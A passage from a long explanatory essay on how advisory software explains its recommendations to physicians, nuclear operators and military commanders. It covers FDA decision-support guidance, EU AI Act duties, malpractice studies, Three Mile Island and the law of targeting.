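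The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may satisfy the fourth criterion in other ways. The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued the current version on 29 January. The current version only deletes a leftover reference to urgent decisions from the discussion of the third criterion.

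To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers tell the professional:

- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients
- what information it needs, how to obtain that information, why it is relevant and how good it must be
- how the software generally arrives at its recommendations, for example from an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning
- what data the developers relied on, so that she can judge whether those patients resemble her own
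- how the software performed in validation studies, including any groups for whom its performance varied widely or remains untested
- what is known and unknown about this patient, such as a missing or unexpected test result.

Only the last item changes from one patient to the next, so a physician who asks "Why not penicillin?" would not find the answer in the first five. The FDA comes close to asking for a trace when it adds that professionals benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline.

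Two of the FDA's examples suggest that it takes this part seriously. One is a program, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, that recommends follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the fourth criterion because the professional can't tell exactly which information it considered, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which variables influenced the recommendation. The other program ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It fails because it doesn't provide the full studies or identify those that best match the patient. A similar program for chemotherapy passes because it does both.

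However, the FDA's list doesn't include a check that the reasons on the screen are faithful, even if a language model wrote them. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test usability, but that can't show whether an explanation is true.

### Urgent decisions and single recommendations

The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis of the advice. It also considers automation bias more likely when people must act quickly. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device. Under the FDA's examples, a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems may avoid device regulation, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

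This is a sensible rule, but it also means that the developer of an urgent alarm can't avoid device regulation by explaining it better.

The FDA's policy on single recommendations changed more in 2026. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment, instead of a set of options, failed the third criterion. Such software still fails, but the FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This isn't a permanent exemption, because the agency could change its policy.

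The consultancy Hardian Health describes the new reading of the criteria as a "pragmatic relaxation" in *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. The law firm Covington is more restrained in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), saying that the FDA has kept many of its existing policies and that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, find it unusual that the FDA made more than minor changes without asking for public comment.

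The new policy is awkward to apply when a physician disagrees with the program, because someone has to decide that only one option is clinically appropriate. A physician who would have chosen penicillin presumably thinks there are at least two. But the old policy encouraged developers to show lists, which aren't always safer. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw five possible diagnoses did worse than those who saw one diagnosis with reasons.

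### An antibiotic program under the four criteria

Suppose a developer sells a program that recommends antibiotics for adults with bone infections who are well enough to wait for laboratory results. It reads the patient's diagnosis, allergies, kidney function and laboratory report, compares them with published guidelines, and ranks several suitable drugs.

| Criterion | Why the program meets it | A change that would make it fail |
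| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | It reads the laboratory's finished report | It identifies the bacterium itself from spectroscopy data |
| 2. Medical information | It uses patient records and published guidelines | It uses claims about treatment that nobody has independently verified |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | It ranks several drugs for the physician to consider | It directs her to give a particular drug |
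| 4. Independent review | It shows the guideline, how the patient matches it and any missing results, and she has time to read them | The developer markets it for suspected meningitis |

If the program showed only one drug, it would resemble one of the FDA's examples, in which software recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The FDA would probably not enforce the device rules, as long as no other drug was clinically appropriate.

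Under the last row of the table, a program that advised on treating bacterial meningitis today, as MYCIN did, would probably be a device, because the disease can kill within hours. This would be so even if the program could answer every question that MYCIN could.

### Regulated devices may explain less

Software that fails any one of the criteria can still be sold, but it is regulated as a device. Depending on the risk, the developer may have to show the FDA that the product is safe and effective, or that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The developer doesn't have to let clinicians independently review the basis of each recommendation, and the FDA can allow a device whose reasoning nobody can follow. A program that checks brain scans for bleeding is a device however clear its explanations are, because it analyses images.

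In effect, US law lets a clinician's review take the place of the regulator's. If the bone infection program meets all four criteria, its developer doesn't have to show the FDA that its advice is accurate before selling it, so the physician is one of the main safeguards against its mistakes. That is a lot to ask of her, because clinicians in experiments often missed errors even when they had an explanation. The health secretary can still bring software back under device regulation, after notice and a period for comment, if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

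When a physician uses a regulated device, somebody has probably examined the evidence for the product. But when the device gives surprising advice, she may have only its general performance to judge that advice by.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require transparency from medical software that is also subject to device law. The Act's definition of AI includes both learned models and systems that reason from knowledge encoded by people, so it would probably cover an expert system like MYCIN.

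The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it generally does for software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment. Annex III of the Act lists other high-risk uses, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency.

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its deployer, which in medicine is usually a hospital, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and input data. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A developer could argue that this requirement doesn't apply to a system that can't provide such information. Article 13 therefore gives a physician a right to good instructions more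 clearly than a right to the reasons for a particular recommendation.

Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or disregard that output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These articles address two of the conditions described earlier, competence and the power to refuse, but they don't guarantee the physician time to examine the advice.

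Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The patient would hold this right, and the hospital would have to provide the explanation. The right applies only to systems in Annex III, which excludes most medical devices. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* notes that some medical devices may fall under that annex, and an emergency triage system is the most likely example.

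In 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), published by a law firm on 29 July, confirms that the amendments are in force. The main changes for medicine are these:

| Article | Who must do what | Does it cover medical devices? | From |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | Developers give hospitals the information they need to interpret and use the output | Yes, if they are high-risk | 2 August 2028 |
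| 14 | Developers make effective human oversight possible | Yes, if they are high-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| 86 | Hospitals explain the system's role to affected patients | Only if they also fall under Annex III | Probably 2 December 2027 in practice |

The date for medical devices had been 2 August 2027, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The firm also describes a proposal to move medical devices to a different part of the Act, which would have stopped most of the high-risk duties from applying to them directly. The final text did not adopt the proposal.

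The date for Article 86 is less certain. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 86. However, those sections also contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a patient would probably struggle to use the Article 86 right before those rules apply. They apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027.

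### When a patient sues

Malpractice law, not the FDA's criteria or the AI Act, determines whether a physician must pay damages for following bad advice or rejecting good advice. In both the United States and Germany, a patient generally has to prove that the physician owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*).

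Courts traditionally judged breach of duty by what other physicians customarily did, but they have moved towards asking what a competent physician would reasonably have done in the circumstances. A program's recommendation is one of those circumstances but doesn't decide the case by itself. A physician may have been unreasonable to follow it or to reject it.

In the United States, a jury decides after hearing experts hired by each side, whereas German courts usually appoint their own medical expert, whose opinion often determines the outcome.

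Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in 2019 that malpractice law might discourage physicians from using AI, because the law favours standard care and a physician who followed a program's unusual advice would take a legal risk. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this with 1,356 American adults. They read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg, and the physician either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. In every version, the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

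Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 physicians from German academic hospitals:

| Program's advice and physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07* |
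| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

*The paper prints 60.07, evidently a misprint. Its other figures imply about 6.07.

Every group rated the physician lowest when she rejected standard advice and gave an unusual dose. Rejecting nonstandard advice gave her little or no protection, even though she then provided standard care. Tobia and colleagues conclude that malpractice law may even encourage physicians to follow AI.

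That is reassuring for people who sell such programs, but less so for a physician who has good reason to disagree. Suppose the program doesn't detect that her patient is an exception to the usual rule. If she overrides its standard advice and the treatment goes badly, she is in the worst position in the table. Tobia and colleagues also note that the two highest-rated physicians in their experiment had followed advice that was wrong for the patient, while the other two had rejected advice that was right.

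The pressure to conform may be weaker than it was. Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. The overall pattern held, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but the main effect shrank by more than half. Differences between the two samples could explain some of the drop.

The researchers also describe accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as statistically equivalent, but their test is lenient. It allows a difference of up to half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points for the American sample, which is more than the 0.71-point penalty they treat as important. The confidence intervals are more informative. For Americans, the difference probably lies between 0.1 points in favour of rejecting the advice and 0.36 points in favour of accepting it. For German physicians, it could be as large as 0.67 points in favour of accepting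 it.

### Disagreeing with a program that was right

Two experiments on missed brain bleeds asked mock jurors for a verdict instead of a rating. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the first, in which Bernstein and colleagues presented more than 1,300 people with cases against radiologists who had missed an abnormality. These are the results for the brain bleed:

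| What the jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| The radiologist worked without AI | Over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its "clear" results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but jurors judged him much more harshly if he had disagreed with a program that turned out to be right. Bernstein suspects that people think AI "gets everything perfect", and that they have more sympathy for the radiologist once they know it makes mistakes.

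A program's error rates may affect how a juror judges a radiologist who dismissed its warning. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show bleeding, and the program flags 90 of those 100 but also 90 of the 900 clear scans. Half of its flags are false alarms. A juror who hears only that the program flagged the scan may think the radiologist ignored an almost certain warning, while one who also knows about the false alarms may see a difficult judgment that went wrong.

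The second experiment varied the radiologist's routine. In both versions, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist still concluded there was no bleeding. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, jurors sided with the patient in 106 of 142 cases (74.7%) when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, and in 74 of 140 (52.9%) when he had also read it beforehand. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0002), but the experiment can't separate the effect of reading the scan twice from that of reading it before seeing the AI's result.

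This gives the radiologist a legal reason to form an opinion before looking at the program's, which also seems wise clinically. But a second reading takes time, and the routine only reduces the penalty for disagreement. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird, one of the researchers, says that radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI. If they defer to it too readily, patients may get unnecessary scans and treatment.

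Fear of a lawsuit would make the clinician reject less of the program's good advice, which would reduce *f* in the earlier calculation, and less of its bad advice, which would reduce *s*.

Participants in all these experiments read a short written scenario, whereas a real jury would hear both sides' experts and discuss the case before reaching a verdict. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, although lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind.

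None of the experiments varied whether the program explained its advice, or whether the physician could give a specific reason for rejecting it. A jury would probably find "the laboratory told me the organism was sensitive to penicillin" more convincing than "I disagreed". But an explanation could also hurt the physician's defence. If the program had displayed the finding that she overlooked, the patient's lawyer could show the jury that it was on her screen.

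### Who should answer for advice that nobody can check?

Critics object that these rules can leave a clinician liable for advice she cannot check. A hospital may install a regulated device that gives no reasons, expect her to use it, and leave her to defend the result. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, finds that traditional legal doctrine places liability squarely on clinicians, and that when nobody can see how a program reached its output, it is harder to establish what caused an error and whether the physician or the developer was negligent. An older article on the UK and Ireland, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, observes that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable.

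*Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey of radiologists in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome involving AI and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

Supporters of shared liability want each party to answer for the mistakes it could have prevented. Suppose the bone infection program recommends a drug the patient is allergic to. If the allergy was on the screen, the physician should have noticed it. If the developer knew that the program often misread allergy records and didn't say so, the developer should pay. If the hospital gave the physician two minutes per patient and ignored her complaints, it should bear some of the cost.

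This is fairer than blaming the physician for everything, and it gives developers and hospitals a reason to fix faults that she can't see. But the patient may then have to work out which of three defendants was at fault, and the program's opacity makes that difficult. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, should help. It lets courts presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant can show that a defect was likely. Reducing the physician's share too far is also risky, because she may be the only person able to notice that the advice doesn't fit the patient.

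Another answer is to require developers to validate every advisory system before sale and publish its error rates. Physicians could then defend following the advice by citing the program's record with similar patients, or defend rejecting it by citing its false alarms. The first brain bleed experiment suggests that jurors would consider such evidence. Validation can also prevent some injuries, whereas shared liability mostly determines who pays for them. In the United States, a validation requirement would close the gap left by the Cures Act, since the FDA only recommends that developers of unregulated software describe their validation results.

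Error rates can't show whether a particular patient is an exception. The fairest standard is therefore probably to hold the physician to the checks she could have made in the time available, such as asking the patient about allergies, reading the laboratory report and considering any reasons the program displayed.

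## Explaining advice to nuclear plant operators

A court asks whether a physician did what a competent colleague would reasonably have done, which leaves her much room for judgment. Nuclear reactor operators have less, because written procedures specify their actions in most situations that engineers have foreseen.

In the United States, only people licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may operate a reactor's controls, and a licensed senior operator supervises them. They answer for their decisions in the control room, although the company that runs the plant is also legally responsible for its safety. After an unexpected shutdown, the operators follow written instructions step by step. US rules let them depart from the plant's licence conditions in an emergency, but only if this is immediately necessary to protect the public and a senior operator approves.

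A physician who disagrees with a program's recommendation of gentamicin can prescribe penicillin instead and defend her choice afterwards. An operator has less freedom to choose her response, but she may still have to decide what is wrong with the plant, because the diagnosis can determine which procedure she follows. Her disagreements with an advisory system are therefore more likely to be about the diagnosis.

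### The light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened as designed. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that a light in the control room had misled the operators. The light showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close, not that the valve had closed. The plant had installed the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier.

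The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a campaign group's account, estimates that 32,000 gallons (about 121,000 litres) left the cooling system through this valve and another outlet in the first 100 minutes. That was more than a third of the system's capacity. The operators could have stopped the leak by closing a backup valve.

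They had other evidence of a leak. BTW Media lists an unusually hot drain pipe, a sump filling with water, rising radiation in the containment building and falling coolant pressure. But no instrument combined these signs into a direct reading of how much water was left. The operators also reduced the flow from the emergency pumps because a high water level in one tank made them think the cooling system had too much water.

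An invented example shows how much it matters to know what a light is connected to. Suppose the valve sticks open once in every 50 times it opens. The light indicates that the valve has closed, but the operator also notices a hot pipe and falling pressure, which together are 45 times as likely if the valve is open as if it is closed.

| What the operator thinks the light reports | Chance the valve is open, judging by the light | Chance after she also considers the pipe and pressure |
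| --- | --- | --- |
| The valve's position, wrongly 1% of the time | 0.02% | 0.9% |
| Only the signal to close | 2% | 48% |

In the first row, she would probably look for another explanation for the hot pipe. In the second, she would have good reason to close the backup valve at once.

The light was an instrument and gave no advice, but an expert system connected to the same signal could have made the same mistake. It might have applied the correct rule that a closed relief valve can't be leaking, but started from the false premise that this one was closed. If the operator asked what that premise was based on, "the valve is closed" would just repeat the error, while "the control system has sent a signal to close the valve" would give her something to check. A trace therefore needs to go back to what the sensor measures.

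A better label might not have been enough, because an operator has to know what a hot drain pipe implies before she can use it to question an indicator light. The President's Commission also found that the operators' training was deficient. They had received no specific training about the danger of water reaching its boiling point in the core, and their simulator could not reproduce the conditions they faced that morning.

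### The first expert systems for operators

In October 1988, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) brought specialists together in Vienna to discuss expert systems for nuclear plants. Their report, the IAEA's *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Safety* (1990), lists about 40 systems, many of them prototypes. One Canadian program looked for seawater leaking into a condenser, and another diagnosed faults in an emergency cooling system. A Hungarian program diagnosed turbine vibration. A French program with 5,000 rules traced failures in a reactor's electrical supply and reported which safety systems they affected.

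The specialists wanted explanations for both developers and operators. They recommended a module to display the rules the program had selected and the hypotheses it had verified, so that an expert could check the program's knowledge. For accidents, they wanted the program to explain its diagnosis of the plant and the emergency procedures. They expected that if the program picked out the most appropriate recovery actions, the operator could concentrate on fewer systems and check its reasoning. That may be optimistic, because the operator will concentrate on the wrong systems if the program picks them out.

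A program from the US Electric Power Research Institute used 70 rules to help operators control a reactor that had suddenly become unstable. It asked them true-or-false questions, displayed intermediate conclusions and sometimes suggested what to do next. The IAEA report says the program was no smarter than the operator but could support her self-confidence. That helps only when the program is right. At Three Mile Island, the operators put too much trust in an indicator light that wrongly suggested a valve was closed.

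The rules in some of these systems followed physical causes more closely than MYCIN's did. DIAREX, a Japanese program for boiling water reactors, could link the closure of a steam valve to a rise in reactor pressure, then to a rise in neutron flux (a measure of how fast the nuclear reaction is running), and then to an automatic shutdown. An operator who saw this chain could check the valve, the pressure and the flux separately. To understand why pressure affects the flux, she would also have to know that higher pressure shrinks the steam bubbles in the water, and that the reaction speeds up when there is less steam.

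Other systems recommended actions. One used a "response tree", a diagram of all the ways to get cooling water into a reactor. Nelson and Blackman tested the tree on the low-pressure injection system of a test reactor in Idaho. The injection system had two pumps, four sources of water and three entry points. With the different pipe routes and other components, the tree contained 144 paths.

The rules for ranking the paths came from discussions with the operators. Some water sources were cleaner than others, and some entry points cooled the core better. One route ranked lower because somebody would have to leave the control room to set its valves in the containment basement. In one example, the main water tank, pump A and the preferred entry point have all failed. The tree rules out every path that needs any of them and selects the best one left.

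This method is good at answering "Why not pump A?" because the operator can see that the program considered pump A, and can ask a colleague to check whether it has really failed. If the pump is working, she knows which paths to reconsider. A physician would get something similar from a ranked list of antibiotics with the reason for rejecting each one.

### What happens when the program and the procedures disagree

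In a paper for the Vienna meeting on how a regulator should treat such programs, Grandi, Ferreri and Kunst of Argentina's atomic energy commission worried that an expert system could add "noise" in an accident if it interpreted the plant's state differently from the operator. They proposed that it reflect the written procedures and recommend the same actions, and that regulators license any other knowledge it contained. They said the program should also account for uncertainty in its models, measurement errors and failed instruments.

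These proposals were not binding. They would make the program easier to license, but the operator would then learn very little from its agreement with the procedures. If engineers wrote its rules from the procedures, it would repeat any mistake in them. An explanation would be more useful for showing why the program identified a particular procedure as applicable.

Grandi and colleagues also wanted the operator to keep control of the plant, partly because people can use creativity and common sense when something unexpected happens. Their two demands can conflict. In an unforeseen accident, the procedures may be wrong, and a program that has to follow them can't suggest anything better. Its explanation might still help if it showed the operator which assumption had failed.

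By 1996, the British company NNC had built Interact to demonstrate how procedures could be put on a screen. Humble and Welbourne describe it in *Use of computers to enhance nuclear power plant diagnosis and operator response* (1998), the IAEA's report on a 1996 meeting in Manchester. The right half of the screen showed one instruction, and the left half showed the measurements it required. The operator answered "yes" or "no", could change her answer, and then went on to the next step.

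NNC could easily have programmed Interact to answer these questions itself. Humble and Welbourne had the operator answer them because an accident might have damaged the sensors, and let her call up other measurements if the usual ones had failed. The display also showed whether a pump or valve had responded to a command, and offered to repeat the command if it had not. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked that information about the relief valve.

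Interact gave very little explanation in words, but it connected each decision to the evidence for it. This may be more useful in a control room than a long justification, as long as the question in the procedure is the right one. Preparing the instructions for the screen also exposed ambiguities, and some steps with no instructions for what to do if an action failed. The designers took most of these problems back to the procedure writers.

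The plant on which NNC based Interact also had a safeguard against a mistaken diagnosis. After a shutdown, the reactor operator followed instructions for a particular type of event. Meanwhile, the supervisor or an assistant checked six basic safety functions, such as core cooling, whatever the apparent cause. If a measurement went beyond the range expected for that event, the supervisor could reconsider the diagnosis and choose different instructions. The supervisor could therefore notice a wrong diagnosis without finding the faulty step in the operator's reasoning, or in a program's.

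### Slow faults and fast ones

Explanations are easiest to use when a fault develops slowly. Siemens built a system called DIWA to monitor water chemistry in power plants. In the IAEA report, Fandrich and Metzner, who worked for Siemens, describe a DIWA rule that detects leaks in the condenser, where separate cooling water turns steam back into water. Cooling water that leaks in brings dissolved salts, which make the plant's water conduct electricity better.

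DIWA gives each symptom a confidence between 0 and 1. When a rule requires several symptoms, it uses the lowest confidence. When either of two symptoms will do, it uses the higher one. With these invented readings, it would report a condenser leak with a confidence of 0.6:

| What the rule requires | Confidence |
| --- | --- |
| Conductivity in the steam generator is rising | 0.9 |
| Conductivity of the main condensate is high (0.7) or rising (0.4) | 0.7 |
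| Conductivity of the water added from outside is constant | 0.8 |
| Conductivity of the feedwater is rising (0.5) or high (0.6) | 0.6 |

The operator can display the rule as a tree and point the mouse at any symptom to see its value. Here she would find that the feedwater reading limits the confidence in the diagnosis. She could ask the laboratory for a fresh sample to check the reading independently, in case the sensor is faulty. She would also see that the rule requires the added water to be constant, presumably to exclude it as the source of the salts. As with MYCIN's certainty factors, 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance of a leak.

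This case could meet all four conditions for using reasons. The operator has time to examine the advice, probably knows enough chemistry to follow it or can ask a chemist, can get another measurement, and is free to disagree because DIWA only advises.

Some faults develop so quickly that an operator would have only seconds to act, too little time for an explanation to be useful. Grandi and colleagues held that a program should never bypass the operator, with one exception for safety systems that have to act immediately after a fault begins. For these faults, the engineers who design and test the automatic protection have to examine its reasoning beforehand.

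Automatic protection can also give operators time to think. Grandi and colleagues describe the approach at one Argentine plant as "stop the reactor first and ask for the causes later". At Three Mile Island, the reactor had already shut down automatically when the relief valve stuck, and the operators then had a slower problem. Spending ten minutes finding out what the light meant would have been well worth it, even though the system would have lost about 3,200 gallons in that time at the average rate for the first 100 minutes.

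Even so, operators in an accident face many alarms at once and may not know which indication to spend those ten minutes on. A note beside the light saying "signal sent, position not measured" would have taken almost no time to read.

Written procedures make it harder to refuse advice that agrees with them. If a program recommends something the procedures forbid, the operator can cite them and reject the advice. If the program and the procedure agree but she thinks both are wrong, she may need her supervisor's approval to do anything else. An explanation that identifies a specific doubtful measurement would help her make her case to the supervisor.

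### Getting a program past the regulator

The specialists at the Manchester meeting expected the operator to remain the main decision-maker for the foreseeable future. They identified three groups who would have to accept an expert system. Regulators would mainly want proof that it complied with the rules, owners would also want better performance from the plant, and operators would care about usability as well because they would use it every day. The specialists recommended involving operators from the start of a project.

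According to the IAEA report, a regulator was likely to ask whether the program would be the operator's only source of information, and what could happen if she acted on bad advice. The specialists suggested that developers be able to trace every piece of knowledge in the program to a design document or a named expert. They also wanted a record of the program's advice and its state at the time, so that investigators could reconstruct what had happened. These records would help an inquiry judge whether an operator had acted reasonably, but they wouldn't necessarily help her during the accident. The specialists thought it would be some time before anyone could make an acceptable case for using expert systems where safety depended on them.

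Regulators are now considering learned models too. The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint paper on AI in 2024. Its topics include human and organisational factors and how to manage an AI system based on its autonomy and the consequences of its failure, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*. NucNet reports that the regulators also call for "the right balance of trust" between operators and AI systems.

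Despite that headline about guidelines, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC (2024) state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. A plant doesn't break a rule by departing from it, and an operator can't use it to demand an explanation. NUREG-0700, which NRC staff use to review control room designs, is guidance, not a regulation. The rules on who may operate a reactor are binding, whether or not a program advises the operators.

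In September 2024 the NRC also held a public workshop on how its existing regulatory framework applies to AI. The NRC's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* describes the workshop series as preparation for future safety reviews.

### Testing advice on a simulator

Nuclear plants have an advantage over hospitals for studying explanations, because they already train operators on realistic simulators. Researchers can choose the fault, and nobody is in danger if the operators follow bad advice.

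DIAREX's developers tested it on a full simulator of a large boiling water reactor, with many faults and some combinations of faults. The IAEA report says that it diagnosed failures quickly and gave guidance in time to be useful. Fast and accurate diagnosis is necessary, but the test didn't show whether operators would believe the program or notice when it was wrong. NNC had not yet tried Interact with operators when Humble and Welbourne described it, so they could claim only that the idea was feasible.

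A better test would give similar crews the same mix of right and wrong diagnoses, but explain them to only half the crews. Researchers could then count how often each group rejected the wrong diagnoses (*s* in the earlier calculation) and the right ones (*f*). The test should include at least one fault like the stuck valve, where the program reasons correctly from a misleading signal, because an explanation that omits the signal's source would probably fail in that case.

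Such an experiment would take a lot of operators' time. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the rejection of wrong advice would require about 384 cases per group, according to the earlier calculation. If a crew could complete four such cases a day, each group would need 96 crew-days on the simulator.

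## Explaining advice to military commanders and missile-warning officers

Unlike a reactor operator, who has to work out what has gone wrong in a machine, a military commander faces an enemy who may be trying to mislead both her and the program that advises her about what he is doing. If she attacks the wrong building, she may kill civilians and have to answer for it in court.

### What a commander answers for

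The main rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible, and they must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If they are unsure whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one.

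The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts that customary law imposes many similar duties. Its policy on weapons with autonomous functions requires commanders and operators to use them "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, according to the US Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

A commander can also be criminally responsible for war crimes her subordinates commit. This generally requires that she knew of the crimes, or had information that should have alerted her to them, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

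Courts judge a commander by what she could reasonably have known at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, although it convicted him of other crimes. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him, and the tribunal accepted that the situation had looked that way to him. This standard is similar to asking what a reasonable physician would have done in the circumstances.

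Suppose a program displays "Building 14: command post, 92%". The commander can't tell whether the 92% rests on a photograph from this morning or a phone call from last month. The display doesn't show who else is in the building or what the command post controls, so she can't estimate the harm to civilians or the military advantage. She needs this information to carry out her duties under Article 57.

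She might reply, as a physician might, that the program has an excellent record. The record is relevant because the law requires feasible checks, not certainty. But she has a duty to verify this particular building, and she would have trouble defending an attack if a drone overhead could have shown that there were children in the yard. An explanation may increase what the law expects of her. If the screen shows that the assessment depends on a month-old phone call, it becomes feasible for her to ask whether anyone has confirmed the information since.

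### Why a good record may not last

An enemy can learn what a program detects and imitate it, whereas an infection doesn't change its symptoms to mislead a physician. Suppose that in tests with 100 missile launchers, a program flags 90 of them along with 10 ordinary trucks, so 90% of its flags are correct. The enemy then puts out 300 inflatable decoys with heaters inside, and the program flags 240 of those too. Now only 90 of its 340 flags are launchers, or 26%, even though the program works exactly as it did in the tests.

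This weakens the objection from accuracy, because the tests measured accuracy against an enemy who hadn't yet adapted. It also makes it more useful to explain which features the program relied on. If an officer knows that it relied on shape and heat, she can look for evidence that a cheap decoy would lack, such as deep tyre tracks or a crew.

Secrecy can prevent an officer from learning why a program made a recommendation. The recommendation may rest on a spy's report of a launcher's position, and the spy could die if too many people saw the report. The officer may therefore see only "reliable source". If two programs each cite a reliable source, she can't tell whether two people saw the launcher or both programs relied on the same person.

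The commander may also never find out whether the advice was right. A hospital laboratory can identify a bacterium a day or two after the physician chooses a drug, but a strike may destroy the evidence. If analysts then record every man killed as a combatant, the program will appear never to have mistaken a civilian man for one. Its record is worth consulting only if someone has investigated the strikes independently.

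Time pressure is the most familiar of these difficulties, and it varies greatly. A commander may have weeks to plan an attack on a bridge, while an air defence crew may have a minute to identify an incoming object.

### What defence researchers learned about explanation

Defence agencies have funded research on explanation since at least the 1980s. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for a four-year project at Ohio State University under its Strategic Computing Program. The project's final report, *Explanation and the Theory of Expert Problem Solving* (Chandrasekaran, 1990), distinguishes explanations of particular decisions, of the knowledge behind them and of the system's strategy. These three kinds correspond closely to what MYCIN, XPLAIN and NEOMYCIN offered clinicians.

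The report also distinguishes explanations based on a record of the system's own reasoning from post hoc ones. Chandrasekaran calls post hoc explanation "concocting" and compares it to a mathematical proof, which can be convincing without retracing how the mathematician discovered the theorem. That comparison is too generous for a targeting program, because a plausible argument that a building is a command post can still be wrong, whereas a valid proof establishes its theorem no matter how anyone found it.

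More useful for a commander is the report's account of where knowledge comes from, because each origin calls for a different justification. The report's examples come from medicine and economics, but the same four types would apply to an invented rule that a building with many radio antennas is probably a headquarters:

| Where the rule came from | How the program could justify it | What an officer could check |
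| --- | --- | --- |
| An authority | "The intelligence manual says so" | How old the manual is, and which army it describes |
| Past examples | "68% of such buildings were headquarters" | Whether those buildings were in similar towns |
| Inference to a cause | "A headquarters would explain the antennas" | Whether a radio station or a taxi company would too |
| Deeper knowledge | "Headquarters staff need to contact many units" | Whether this army uses cables or couriers instead |

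Like Wallis and Shortliffe, Chandrasekaran wanted explanations both to help users judge a conclusion and to convince them of it.

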